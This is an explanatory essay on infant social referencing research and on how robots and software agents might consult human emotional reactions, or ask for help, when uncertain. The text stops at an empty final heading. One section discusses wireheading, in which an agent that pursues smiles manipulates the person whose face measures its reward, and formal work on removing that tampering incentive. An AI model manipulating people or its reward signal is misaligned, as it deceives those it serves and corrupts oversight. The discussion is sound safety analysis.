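# Should AI Agents Consult Human Emotional Reactions When Uncertain? Lessons from Infant Social Referencing

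## Social referencing and what it would mean for an AI agent

Social referencing is the use of another person's emotional reaction to decide how to respond to something one is unsure about. I-LABS's *Social Referencing*, a University of Washington teaching module, gives the example of a toddler who climbs to the top of a slide that looks steeper than any he has tried, then turns to look at his caregiver's face. If he sees fear, he will probably stay put, and if he sees reassurance, he will probably slide down. This example has all the parts of the process. The toddler is the uncertain learner, and the slide is the referent, meaning the object, event or planned action in question. The caregiver is the observer, the person whose reaction the learner consults. The caregiver's expression is the affective signal, which can be any visible or audible sign of emotion, such as a face, a tone of voice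 or a posture. Finally, the learner behaves differently because of that signal.

Social referencing differs from emotional contagion, in which one newborn's crying can set off a whole nursery but the other babies learn nothing about what upset the first. Walle, Reschke and Knothe (2017), in *Social Referencing*, distinguish the two because a referencing infant actively seeks information and connects the adult's emotion with a particular thing. Their best evidence is that an infant's behaviour doesn't always match its expression. On the visual cliff, a glass-topped table with an apparent drop, an infant may smile at a frightened parent and still refuse to cross. Repacholi and Meltzoff (2018) add that an infant who merely caught the adult's fear should hold back from familiar and puzzling objects alike, but infants don't.

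The idea of social referencing took shape in the early 1980s. Psychologists had long neglected emotion, partly because many thought it had no causal role in behaviour and partly because they doubted that anyone could measure it. Campos (1982), in *Human Emotions*, describes how a group in Denver that included Robert Emde, Mary Klinnert, James Sorce and Marilyn Svejda set out to show that emotional expressions regulate other people's behaviour. Campos defined social referencing as a two-stage process of seeking emotional information from someone who matters and then using it to decide how to behave. In Klinnert's experiments, an attractive but slightly frightening toy robot entered the room while the mother posed an expression.

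In 1982 Saul Feinman, who came to the subject from sociology, proposed a much wider definition of social referencing. As Bretherton (1992) explains in *Social referencing, intentional communication, and the interfacing of minds in infancy*, Feinman counted any case in which an infant relies on someone else's appraisal, including practical instruction and advice that the infant never sought. For machines, the narrower sense is more interesting. Robots that ask questions and get answers are already familiar, but a robot that changes its plan after glancing at someone's face is a stranger idea that needs its own defence.

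The age at which infants start social referencing depends on how it is measured. Ehli, Wolf and colleagues (2020) put the start at 7 to 10 months in *Determining the Function of Social Referencing*. Campos reported that a mother's voice regulates infants' behaviour at eight and a half months. Mumme and Fernald used a stricter test, in which infants watched a filmed actor react to an object and then had the chance to play with it. According to *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve-Month-Olds' Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration*, 12-month-olds in that test avoided the object after a negative reaction, but 10-month-olds did not.

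Researchers also disagree about whether infants look to others for information or for comfort. Ehli and colleagues found support for both. Infants mostly look more at an unfamiliar experimenter than at their mother, which favours information, but in the few studies that varied the threat, they looked more as the situation grew more frightening, which favours comfort. Ehli and colleagues suspect that the purpose of looking depends on the circumstances. No one has shown that a robot has distress to soothe, so the analogy covers only information-seeking, and some of the infant evidence may reflect comfort-seeking instead.

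### A robot, a table and a stack of papers

Suppose a home robot is clearing a table and finds an unlabeled stack of papers beside the recycling bag. Its instructions don't cover this case, but the owner is in the room, watching. Frandino (2026) reported in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* that a San Francisco company is already offering a robot cleaning service in cluttered, unpredictable homes, though the experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* thought wider adoption would take years.

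To do what the toddler does, the robot must complete a loop of six steps. First, it must notice that it is unsure, which it may well fail to do, since a robot confident that loose paper is rubbish will never look up. Second, it must look at the owner or listen. Third, it must read the reaction, such as a frown. Fourth, it must work out what the frown is about, which may not be the papers, since the owner may also be holding a phone. Fifth, it must weigh the frown against whatever else it knows, such as the fact that the stack was lying next to the recycling. Sixth, it must act or hold back. Infants manage all this without instruction, but for an engineer each step is a separate problem that can go wrong in its own way, and a mistake at one step spoils everything after it. For example, reading a frown correctly doesn't help if the robot thinks the frown is about the papers when it is about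 a phone call.

A software agent tidying a shared folder may find files that seem to belong to nobody. Without a camera, it has only the user's typed words, or perhaps a voice, to consult. A voice still carries a good deal. Walle and colleagues give the example of someone announcing that smoke is filling the room, which is a statement of fact in a flat tone but also a reason to leave when the speaker sounds frightened. Typing removes most of that, leaving word choice, punctuation and the occasional "wait, what?". The software user also sees nothing until the agent displays its plan, whereas the owner of the table can see the robot's hand move toward the papers, so the software agent must supply the referent itself before there is a reaction to consult.

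### Four things to do with a frown

Suppose the owner does frown, and the robot correctly connects the frown with the papers. It might consult the frown once, as evidence about this stack on this evening, without otherwise changing its behaviour. It might learn from the frown, and next week treat unlabelled paper differently without looking at anyone. Or it might make the owner's expression a goal, choosing actions to see fewer frowns and more smiles.

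Infants consult and learn at the same time. I-LABS notes that the toddler who has gone down the slide a few times stops checking. Campos thought much of the value of social referencing lay in this learning, since a child who reaches for a poisonous plant and hears a gasp learns to avoid it without falling ill. In machines it is better to keep consulting and learning separate, because a robot that misreads a frown loses one stack of papers, but can lose every later stack as well if it learns from the mistaken reading.

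Most technical work on reactions has been about learning. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) study how an agent can improve at a task from implicit feedback, their term for reactions people give without meaning to instruct the agent. Some of the work they review comes closer to having the agent pursue reactions. Zadok and colleagues, for instance, modelled how likely human demonstrators were to smile during a task, then biased an agent toward behaviour that raised the predicted smiling. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes a similar distinction between two designs. One treats a facial expression as immediate feedback on what the agent has just done. The other, called face valuing, treats expressions as reward and seeks the largest total over time.

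An agent that pursues favorable human reactions risks wireheading, which *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines as manipulating the apparatus that measures reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. If the agent's reward is measured from a person's facial expressions, wireheading means manipulating that person.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that an agent can have a motive to tamper with a signal even if it treats the signal strictly as evidence. An agent that pursues the signal r picks the action with the highest expected r. A more careful agent keeps a probability C(u) for each guess u at what the person values, revises it to C(u | s, r) when it sees r in state of the world s, and picks the action with the highest expected u(s). In the paper's model, an untampered signal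 equals the value the person places on the state. The careful agent's estimate of u(s) after seeing r is therefore r, so it ranks its actions as the first agent does and has the same motive to tamper.

Their repair is to forbid actions that would push the agent's beliefs in a direction it can foresee. For every guess u, the beliefs it expects to hold afterwards must average out to the belief it holds now:

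C(u) = Σ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r), summed over all signals r

Here B(r | s) is the probability the agent gives to receiving signal r in state s. They explain the condition with a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not change a person's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should, and holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes is cheating. A robot that lifts the stack and says brightly "just old flyers!", expecting a nod, cheats in the same way. It could have predicted the nod whatever the papers were, so the nod is no evidence about them.

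All three uses leave the choice with the robot. A robot that defers instead asks the owner whether to recycle or keep the stack, and does what the owner says. The difference is clearest when the owner's face is blank, because a robot that consults learns little and decides on its other evidence, while a robot that defers waits for an answer. Deference has its own formal literature, built around assistance games, in which an agent tries to maximise a person's payoff without being certain what the person wants.

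### What a reaction can settle

The robot could be unsure about two different things. It may not know what the papers are, which is a question of fact. Or it may know that they are last year's bank statements but not whether this owner keeps old statements.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for software agents to distinguish uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about the world. The agent generates several interpretations of the request and works out its next action under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the user has the missing information and the agent should ask. If they don't, but the agent is still uncertain what to do under each one, it should check the world. The total uncertainty about the next action is the sum of the disagreement between interpretations and the average uncertainty within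 each. For example, a customer who asks for a "later" flight has to explain what counts as later, but asking for a ticket number that is already in the database wastes the customer's time.

They also found that, across 19,022 steps from a benchmark of retail and airline service tasks, 89.1% of the cases of uncertainty concerned facts about the world and 10.9% concerned the user. Customer service relies on databases, so the mix may well be different in a kitchen. But if the ratio is similar for software agents generally, reading the user's mood will do little to resolve most of their uncertainty.

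Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, similarly distinguishes an agent's confidence in its action from its doubt about whether the request was complete. An agent that is unsure because a shop has many similar shirts should take more care, but one that is unsure because the user never mentioned a size should ask. *Vision* (2026), on home assistants, also proposes waiting for another reading when a sensor is briefly unreliable, instead of asking the user. Some uncertainty doesn't need to be resolved. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), an agent looking for an apartment doesn't need to ask how the user ranks the criteria if the same apartment comes out best under every ranking. Similarly, the robot doesn't need to ask about the papers if it can put them on a shelf, where they do no harm whether or not the owner wants them.

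A person's reaction mainly reduces uncertainty about what that person wants. It reduces uncertainty about facts only when the person reacting knows the facts, and here the infant and the robot are in nearly opposite positions. The infant at the plant knows less about the world than the adult does, so it can learn a lot about plants from the adult's gasp. A capable agent may know more than its owner about what a document is or what a command will delete, but much less about what the owner would mind losing. If the owner has forgotten that a signed contract is in the stack, a relaxed face shows only how the owner feels about the papers, so the robot would do better to read the top sheet.

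### The first case for looking, and the first case against

An agent can learn from people's emotional reactions without anyone having to stop and teach it. People scowl at robot vacuums whether or not the vacuum can use the reaction, as Cui and colleagues point out. Reactions also need no words, which helps when the owner is on the phone or can't quickly say what is wrong. They also cover cases that nobody thought to specify. For example, an owner who sees the wrong stack of paper going into a recycling bag will very likely react, even though no one writes a rule about unlabelled paper beside the bag.

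Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) provide field evidence for that last step in *Signal or 'Noise'*. They left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 39 interactions with 49 people. The robot had no social behaviour, yet people visibly reacted to all but one of its 43 errors (97.67%). For 58% of the errors, somebody also volunteered useful detail aloud.

The same study also provides evidence for the case against. The reactions were slow, beginning 18.8 seconds on average after the error first became visible, and the delay varied widely. By then the robot would already have put the papers in the bag. A robot that stopped and held up the stack first might get a quicker response, but the coffee robot never tried this, so we can't tell from its results. The reactions were also ambiguous. People smiled at 60% of the errors, and they smiled in 62% of the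 interactions when no error was under way. Cui and colleagues list satisfaction, encouragement, amusement and frustration among the things a smile can mean. Grimaces were a much clearer signal because they appeared only during errors, but they accompanied only 21% of them. People also reacted to phones, companions and passers-by.

Observers can also be wrong. Some of the coffee drinkers took correct behaviour for a mistake, such as when the robot gripped a cup tightly, or took two cups so that the drink would not be too hot to hold. The opposite error, staying calm when something is wrong, is worse. Walle and colleagues describe an experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room. Participants were less likely to go for help when the experimenters' confederates sat there looking unconcerned. These adults were doing what the toddler does on the slide, and the calm faces misled them.

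Those calm expressions were also deliberate. Anyone who knows that a robot relies on people's expressions can fake one. For example, a visitor who wants the papers gone only has to smile as the robot picks them up.

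## When infants follow an adult's emotion and when they ignore it

A faked smile works only on a learner that relies heavily on smiles. In the best-known experiment on social referencing, one-year-olds seemed to decide whether to cross an apparent drop almost entirely by looking at their mothers' faces. Later experiments used real slopes and drops, where infants who judged badly fell, and found that infants relied less on their mothers.

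### The visual cliff

James Sorce, Robert Emde, Joseph Campos and Mary Klinnert published the experiment in 1985. They set the visual cliff's apparent drop at 30 cm because infants in pilot trials had paused at that height and looked toward their mothers. Boise describes the procedure in the textbook chapter *Infant Emotions*. The mother stood at the far end, smiled and put a toy on the glass, and the infant began to crawl to her. When the infant was partway across, she switched to a posed expression of fear, anger, sadness, interest or joy. She was not allowed to speak or gesture. Each 12-month-old had one trial of up to two minutes.

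None of the 17 infants who saw a fearful face crossed to the mother, while 74% of those who saw a happy face did. *When Infants Take Mothers' Advice* (Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues, 2008) also gives figures of 73% for interest and 11% for anger, and Boise gives 33% for sadness. Infants crossed about as often for an interested face as for a joyful one, so they didn't need a sign of something pleasant to go ahead. More crossed for a sad face than for an angry one, so they may not have been simply sorting faces into pleasant and unpleasant. This result is harder to interpret, though, because the difference is only about four infants if the other groups were about as large as the fear group.

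Sorce's team also tested infants on the table with no drop, or by some accounts a drop of a few centimetres. According to I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment*, nearly 75% of the infants never looked at the caregiver, and those who did look and saw fear crossed anyway. So infants can disregard a frightened face, though at most about a quarter of these infants saw one.

Later studies had trouble replicating the main result. In 1987, Bradshaw, Goldsmith and Campos, the last of whom had been on the original team, found that 63% of infants did not cross a 25.7 cm drop even though their mothers posed positive faces. In 2004, Vaish and Striano found that infants took an average of 215 seconds to cross toward a positive face. Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues point out that the original study, with its two-minute limit, would have counted such a slow crossing as a refusal.

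In *Decisions at the Brink*, Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016) doubt that the original design could show how infants weigh their mother's expression against what they see for themselves. About 40% of the infants dropped out, perhaps because their mother's silent, frozen face upset them. Many of the others never looked at their mothers before crossing. Each infant could have only one trial, because infants who touch the glass soon learn that it will hold them.

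Their most damaging point is that 11 of the 17 infants who saw a fearful face went over the edge before they retreated, and would have fallen if the glass hadn't held them up. The fearful face only kept them from finishing the crossing. A robot that checks its owner's face while its hand is already opening over the recycling bag would be in much the same position.

The 30 cm drop wasn't ambiguous either. Crawling over a real drop becomes unsafe for 12-month-olds at a height between 6 and 23 cm, depending on the infant, and they avoid crawling over real drops of 30 cm. The smile may therefore have persuaded 74% of infants to do something that looked dangerous. If so, infants are a poor model for any robot that strangers could influence in the same way. A less worrying explanation is that the smile only kept infants at the edge long enough to pat the glass and find that it was solid. The experiment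 can't separate these two explanations.

It is also unclear whether infants are responding to the adult's fear or to the adult's smile. *Parent to Offspring Fear Transmission via Modeling in Early Life* reviews 23 studies in which parents reacted to something new. Of these, 21 compared a fearful parent only with a cheerful one, and the other two added a neutral parent. If infants hold back as much when the parent is neutral as when the parent is frightened, then the smile is what changes their behavior. A designer who wants a robot to stop at a frown, but never to go ahead because of a smile, needs evidence that frowns have an effect of their own, and most of these studies can't provide it.

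### Fitting the risk to each infant

Some toddlers can easily walk down a slope that would make others fall, so Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues built a carpeted walkway with a middle section that a garage-door opener could tilt in steps of 2°. The walkway had no safety glass, but an experimenter walked alongside and caught any infant who fell.

The researchers first had to find each infant's limit. The infant started on an easy 4° slope, with adults cheering and offering toys and dry cereal at the bottom. After a successful walk, the experimenter made the ramp 6° steeper. After two failures or refusals in a row, the experimenter made it 4° shallower. They continued until they found the steepest slope the infant could walk down on at least two thirds of its tries, while failing or refusing at least two thirds of the time on slopes 2°, 4° and 6° steeper. This took about 31 trials per infant. The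 limits of the 24 infants, all about 18 months old, ranged from 12° to 40°, so any single slope would have been easy for some of them and too steep for others.

The next trials used no toys or cereal, and only the mother encouraged or warned the infant. In one block of trials she urged the infant to walk down, and in another she tried to prevent it, as if the ramp were a sheet of ice. She could use her face, voice, words and hands however she liked, but she had to ignore how steep the ramp was. The infants faced slopes of 4° and 50°, as well as slopes 10° below their own limit, at the limit, and 10° above it.

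Mothers might have sounded more worried when the slope was steep, whatever their instructions. To check, 18 lab members watched clips of the mothers with the slope out of view. They told encouragement from discouragement 89% of the time but guessed the steepness no better than chance. So if infants behaved differently on different slopes, they had judged the slopes for themselves.

On slopes at the limit of their ability, infants tried to walk on 74% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 27% when their mothers discouraged them. The message made no reliable difference on the other slopes, where infants walked on about 91% of safe trials and 12% of risky ones. Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues note that if they had used only the 4° and 50° slopes, they would have wrongly concluded that infants don't take advice. A robot's designers could easily make the same mistake. If they test it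 only on pizza flyers and passports, they will find that looking at the owner never improves its choices.

The limit also moves with the infant's abilities. In a follow-up that Karasik and colleagues describe, experimenters dressed 18-month-olds in slippery Teflon-soled shoes. These infants could normally manage shallow slopes without advice, whether barefoot or in rubber soles. In the slippery shoes, they followed their mothers' advice on slopes from 15° down to flat ground. This is some of the best evidence that infants defer based on what they can do at the moment, not on how steep a ramp looks. Similarly, a robot with a worn gripper would need to consult its owner about cups it used to carry without asking.

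In the slope experiments, the mothers said things like "Come on" and "No", wagged their fingers and sometimes warned that the infant would fall, so an infant could respond to the words without reading any emotion. The mothers also gave advice whether or not the infant looked for it. Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues did this because infants seldom ask for advice on their own, and few would have asked on the easy and hopeless slopes. Only 24 of the 46 infants supplied complete data, mostly because the others became too fussy. The slope experiments control the risk, which the visual cliff doesn't, but only the visual cliff isolates the mother's face. Neither shows how much weight an infant gives to a frown alone when the risk is at the limit of its ability.

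Infants may respond less to a fainter emotional signal. In *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve-Month-Olds' Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration*, 54 infants watched videos of actors putting toys into a box, with their faces out of view. The actors moved one toy as if happy and the other as if afraid or disgusted. The infants then looked more at the happily moved toy, but they touched both toys for the same amount of time and showed no preference for which to touch first. However, these were ordinary bath toys, so the infants had little reason to want advice.

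### New walkers at the edge

The 18-month-olds had been walking for nearly six months on average. To see what happens with less practice, Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues put two groups of 12-month-olds on the slopes (*Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific*, 2008). The 26 crawlers had been crawling for three and a half months on average, and the 25 walkers had been walking for just over one month.

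The crawlers almost never tried the 50° slope, but the new walkers tried it on 58% of trials. They tried it 48% of the time even when their mothers discouraged them. They also couldn't use what they had learned as crawlers. Adolph and colleagues describe an earlier study in which infants faced the same 36° slope on back-to-back trials. The infants avoided it when they started in their familiar crawling posture but fell down it when they started upright.

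The crawlers made the opposite but milder mistake of being too cautious. All of them could manage a 4° slope, and they crawled down it on 98% of trials when their mothers encouraged them, but on only 75% when their mothers discouraged them. A warning can therefore stop learners from doing things they already do well.

Karasik and colleagues then replaced the ramp with a sheer drop. A hydraulic lift lowered the landing platform by 0 to 90 cm, and the largest drop was taller than the infants. As before, the experimenters first found each infant's limit. They then tested 30 infants on five drops: 1 cm, 90 cm, the infant's limit, and 6 cm either side of that limit. Mothers encouraged their infants in one block of trials and discouraged them in the other.

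| Group | Infants | Average practice in that posture | Average limit | Drops where the mother's message changed how often they crawled or walked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month-old crawlers | 11 | 4.3 months | 12.0 cm | At the limit and 6 cm below it |
| 12-month-old new walkers | 10 | 1.4 months | 5.4 cm | At the limit and at 90 cm |
| 18-month-old walkers | 9 | 5.4 months | 16.1 cm | At the limit only |

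All three groups went down the 1 cm step whatever their mothers signalled. The experienced crawlers and walkers rarely tried the two dangerous drops, even when their mothers encouraged them. The new walkers stepped off the 90 cm drop on 45% of encouraged trials and 30% of discouraged ones. They stepped off the drop 6 cm beyond their limit on 55% of encouraged trials and 64% of discouraged ones, so the warnings didn't deter them there. With only ten new walkers and one or two trials each, the gap at 90 cm comes to about two attempts. But six of the ten tried to walk off that drop at least once, so the attempts didn't all come from one or two infants.

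Because walking infants become upset after frequent falls, Karasik and colleagues don't think new walkers are simply used to falling. They think the infants don't recognise that the drop is dangerous or that they can't judge it themselves. A mother's warning is most useful to infants in this state, but these infants made little use of it.

The experienced 18-month-olds often sat down and scooted over the edge, or turned round and backed down feet first. They used methods like these on 48% of trials, although their mothers never suggested them. When a mother called "Come on" from below a dangerous drop, they usually found a safe way to reach her. When she discouraged them from drops at or just past their limit, they used these methods half as often and stayed on the platform three times as often. They seem to have followed their mothers on whether to come down and worked out for themselves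 how to do it. A robot could treat an owner's nod the same way, as a sign that it should clear the table but not that everything on it should go in the recycling.

### Information or comfort

Researchers still disagree about whether infants look to adults for information or for comfort. Ehli and colleagues explain that the two accounts predict different responses to threat. If infants want information, they should look at adults less as a situation becomes more threatening, because an obvious threat leaves less to find out. If they want comfort, they should look more and show more distress, since a greater threat is more upsetting. Both accounts predict that infants will explore less as the threat grows, so a frightened infant's refusal to cross or touch something doesn't show which account is right.

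The evidence that infants look at adults for comfort comes from only a few experiments. In one, infants at a steeper visual cliff were more aroused and looked at adults more than infants at a flatter one. In another, infants looked at adults more after a toy dog barked than before.

The cliff result doesn't settle whether infants look at adults for information or for comfort. Ehli and colleagues treat the flatter cliff as more ambiguous, but the slope and drop-off experiments show that ambiguity depends on the infant's ability. If an infant could easily handle the flatter cliff, a deeper one would have been closer to its limit and left it less sure what to do, so the information account would also predict more looking at the deeper cliff. A fairer test would match the drops to each infant's ability and count how often the infant looks at the adult. Looking should peak near the limit of the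 infant's ability if infants want information, but keep increasing with depth if they want comfort. The slope and drop-off experiments can't test this, because the mothers gave their messages without waiting for the infants to look at them.

The main evidence that infants look to adults for information rather than comfort is that they prefer to look at an unfamiliar experimenter. But the mother is often close by, so an infant may get all the comfort it needs from her presence and be free to look at someone else. Measuring distress does little to settle the question, because most studies that compared familiar and unfamiliar adults found no difference in how upset the infants were, and few of the infants were very upset to begin with.

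The 18-month-olds on the slopes rarely frowned or cried either, and they did so no more often on steep slopes than on shallow ones. *Fear of Heights in Infants?* (Adolph, Kretch and LoBue, 2014) argues that there is no compelling evidence that infants fear heights at all. It proposes that they avoid a large drop because they can perceive that their bodies won't manage it. An infant who isn't frightened has little need of comfort, so when the 18-month-olds followed their mothers' messages on slopes at the limit of their ability, they were probably using them as information. This doesn't explain why infants look up in the first place.

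Ehli and colleagues suggest that infants may seek information when something is puzzling but mild, and comfort when it is plainly frightening. When they wrote in 2020, no single experiment had varied both the level of threat and the adult's familiarity, and they recommended running one.

Whether infants look to adults for information or for comfort affects how much of the mechanism a robot could borrow. If they look for information, a designer can copy the whole sequence, including how the infant stops looking once the situation is clear. If they look for comfort, a calm face may change what an infant does by soothing it, without telling it anything new about the cliff. A robot built on that pattern would become less cautious whenever its owner looked relaxed, even if the owner was relaxed about something else. How often infants look would also be a poor guide to how often a robot should.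 There is good reason for a robot to check more often when mistakes would do more harm, but that reason doesn't depend on why infants look.

### Weighing advice without obeying it

The dispute matters less for how infants respond once they have received a message. None of the 24 infants in the first slope study followed their mothers' advice on every slope. Nineteen walked more often on slopes at the limit of their ability when their mothers encouraged them, four ignored their mothers on every slope, and one was inconsistent.

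Infants still took in their mothers' advice when they didn't follow it. The 18-month-olds took about 10 seconds to decide when their mothers discouraged them, compared with about 4 when their mothers encouraged them. On the drop-offs, infants in all three groups hesitated nearly twice as long after discouragement, even at heights they went on to descend. Karasik and colleagues considered two explanations for how experienced infants used advice. Infants might judge the drop first and attend to their mothers only if they couldn't decide, or they might take in the message every time but let what they see outweigh it when the drop is clearly safe or clearly dangerous. The hesitation at every height fits the second explanation better.

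Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues suggest that a sudden "No!" stops the infant before it has any idea what is wrong, much as a shout would stop an adult. The infant then has time to look back and forth between its mother and the slope and work out that she means the slope. After that, it weighs her warning against what it has seen and felt for itself. A robot could treat a gasp the same way, since pausing for a few seconds delays the task only slightly and doesn't commit the robot to giving it up.

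They also think that, on slopes at the limit of their ability, the infants recognised that their own perception wasn't good enough. That may be true, but a simpler process would produce much the same behaviour. Suppose an infant walks whenever it puts its chance of staying upright above 50%, and a warning always takes 20 points off its estimate. On an easy slope the estimate falls from 95% to 75%, and the infant still walks. At its limit the estimate falls from 55% to 35%, and the infant stays. On a hopeless slope the infant wouldn't have walked anyway. The warning therefore changes the decision only near the limit, and the infant never has to notice that it is unsure. Slippery shoes would lower its estimates on shallow slopes, so a warning could change its decision there too. The crawlers who gave up on a 4° slope are harder to explain this way, unless they underrated themselves. They may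 have, since Adolph and colleagues suspect that crawlers were overly cautious.

A robot could weigh a frown in this way without a separate measure of its uncertainty, though it would still need one to know when to look at a person's face. It would also depend heavily on its own estimates. For example, a new walker who is 90% sure that it can step off a 90 cm drop is still 70% sure after the warning, so it steps off.

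## Noticing uncertainty before consulting anyone

A robot that is wrongly confident, like an infant who has just learned to walk and is at the edge of a drop, has no reason to look at anyone, so the later steps can achieve only so much. Suppose a robot would missort 20 of 100 stacks of paper but has doubts about only five of those 20. Even if it reads its owner's face perfectly every time it looks, it will still missort 15 stacks.

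A reaction the robot didn't look for, such as a shout, could save some of the 15, but only if the owner sees the mistake coming.

### Children who look up when they don't know

Most early studies of social referencing assumed that infants look to adults when a situation is ambiguous. Kim and Kwak (2010), in *Uncertainty matters*, tested this by showing 12- and 16-month-olds pleasant, unpleasant and ambiguous toys while the mother or a stranger gave a happy or fearful message. Infants looked at the adult sooner and more often when the toy was ambiguous, and they tended to adjust their feelings and behaviour to the message only in that case.

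Ambiguity is easier to control in a word-learning task. *Children's social referencing reflects sensitivity to graded uncertainty* (Hembacher, deMayo and Frank, 2017) tested 80 children aged 2 to 5. An experimenter put one or two objects on a table, named one of them and asked the child to put it in a bucket. Some objects were familiar, such as a toy cow, and others were unfamiliar, such as a nozzle, and had invented names such as "dawnoo". The child could tell which object the experimenter meant unless there were two unfamiliar ones. That combination added about 0.6 of a look per trial while the child was moving an object to the bucket. Neither a second object nor unfamiliarity alone made children look more.

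A second experiment, with 80 children aged 3 and 4, added an intermediate case. If a toy lion and an unfamiliar object are on the table, a child can work out that "blicket" probably means the unfamiliar one. The experimenter looked at the right object while naming it for half the children, and at the middle of the table for the other half. In the intermediate case, children looked up more only when the experimenter's gaze gave no clue. They seem to have responded to how much evidence they had, not just whether they had any. But with two unfamiliar objects, they kept looking up even after a helpful gaze. Hembacher and colleagues think the children needed both clues to feel sure.

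These children may have been looking for an encouraging face or for a hint about which object was right. *I don't know but I know who to ask* found that 12-month-olds who were unsure what a word referred to looked to the more knowledgeable adult, and concluded that the infants wanted facts rather than emotion. So the same uncertainty can lead a child to look for an emotional reaction, a fact or practical help.

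Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don’t know*, studied how infants ask for practical help. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and 20-month-olds had to wait 3 to 12 seconds before pointing to one. On some trials a curtain blocked the view, so the infant could only guess. The researchers taught 40 infants that they could turn to a parent for help instead of pointing, and gave another 40 no such option.

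When they pointed, infants who could ask a parent for help were right 66% of the time, compared with 56% for infants who couldn't. They asked more often after longer delays and when they hadn't seen where the toy went. Infants who could ask gave fewer wrong answers, but their share of right answers across all trials was the same. This is slightly odd, because an infant who has forgotten which box holds the toy will guess correctly half the time, so asking for help should have removed lucky guesses as well as errors. Goupil and colleagues argue that greater motivation doesn't explain the improvement, but involving a parent may have made the infants try a little harder on the trials where they didn't ask.

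Of the 40 infants who could ask for help, two asked on every trial and 14 never asked. Those 14 did no better than a second group of infants who didn't have the option. They may have been overconfident or may not have understood the task. Infants in the second group sometimes turned to their parents too, but no more often on the harder trials. Infants apparently had to learn that help was available before they would use it selectively.

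Infants also seem to distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. Gweon and Schulz found that when 16-month-olds couldn't make an object work, they asked for help if they themselves seemed the more likely cause, and tried another object if the object did.

Young children are much worse at reporting their confidence in words than at showing it in their behaviour. Hembacher and colleagues cite a memory study in which 3-year-olds said they were equally sure of their right and wrong answers. *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* found that infants can estimate their confidence in a decision and notice their own errors before they can talk. It makes sense to check whether a machine, too, behaves differently when it is likely to be wrong, and not just whether it says it is unsure.

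### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident an agent is and how often it is right. If a robot is 90% confident about each of 100 stacks and sorts 90 of them correctly, it is well calibrated. If it sorts only 70 correctly, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If this overconfident robot looks at its owner only when its confidence falls below 80%, it will never look, even though it gets 30 stacks wrong.

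Besides being well calibrated, the robot's confidence has to be lower in the cases where the robot is more likely to be wrong. Suppose that 50 of the stacks are junk mail, which it always sorts correctly, and 50 are mixed papers, which it sorts correctly 60% of the time. It gets 80 of the 100 stacks right, so if it reports 80% confidence for every stack, it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is the same for junk mail and mixed papers, so any threshold makes it look for every stack or for none.

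### Using past cases to decide when to ask

Engineers can correct for a robot's overconfidence without retraining it. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses an agent's record on past cases to set how much confidence is enough. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that use a language model to plan their actions. One of their examples is a robot that has to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. In simplified form, the method works like this:

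1. Collect N past cases in which the right action is known. Ren and colleagues typically used 400.
2. In each case, have the model list several possible actions and give each a score between 0 and 1. Record the shortfall, which is 1 minus the score of the right action.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate ε. Sort the shortfalls from smallest to largest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
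4. In a new case, keep every action that scores at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one action is left, do it. Otherwise, ask the person.

With 19 past cases and an acceptable failure rate of 20%, q is the 16th smallest shortfall. If q is 0.7, the robot considers only actions that score at least 0.3. If recycling a stack scores 0.9 and keeping it scores 0.07, the robot recycles the stack. If the scores are 0.55 and 0.35, both actions remain and the robot asks.

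If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its shortfall is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20. It will therefore be among the smallest 16 at least 80% of the time, and then the right action stays on the list. This holds even if the model's scores are badly calibrated, though a model with poor scores tends to need help more often. In the researchers' kitchen task, one model needed help in 67% of cases and a weaker one in 86%.

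The kitchen robot chose the right plan in 87% of cases with help and 62% without it. In another task, a robot arm that sorted toy food over several steps asked for help in 92% of trials. The researchers had made these tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot in an ordinary home might ask less often, but meeting the guarantee can still require many questions.

The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly, but a robot gets less reliable information from reading a face than from asking. If the robot consults its owner in 67% of cases and misreads the reaction in a fifth of those, it could add about 13 percentage points of error, and a guaranteed success rate of 85% could fall to 72%. A frown also counts only against the action the robot is about to take, which is enough to settle the choice when two actions are left on the list, but not when there are three.

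### New situations

The ranking argument fails if the new case comes from a different source. Suppose engineers calibrate the robot on junk mail, magazines and bills, and it then finds a handwritten will. If the model gives 0.95 to recycling the will, only one action remains, so the robot recycles it without asking. The threshold corrects for the model's overconfidence about the calibration papers, but nobody has measured its overconfidence about wills.

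A robot can fail often on rare cases even when the calibration data include them, because the guarantee covers only its average success rate. If it handles 83 of 90 flyers correctly but only 2 of 10 contracts, its success rate is still 85%.

Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration cases in the user's own home. Those cases would then be more like the ones it meets later, but labeling 400 examples of a multi-step task took about four hours, and the objects in a home change. The robot could also treat an unfamiliar situation as a reason to look at its owner, even when its model is confident. The children in the word-learning experiments didn't look up just because an object was new, but they had little to lose by choosing the wrong one.

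### How often software agents ask

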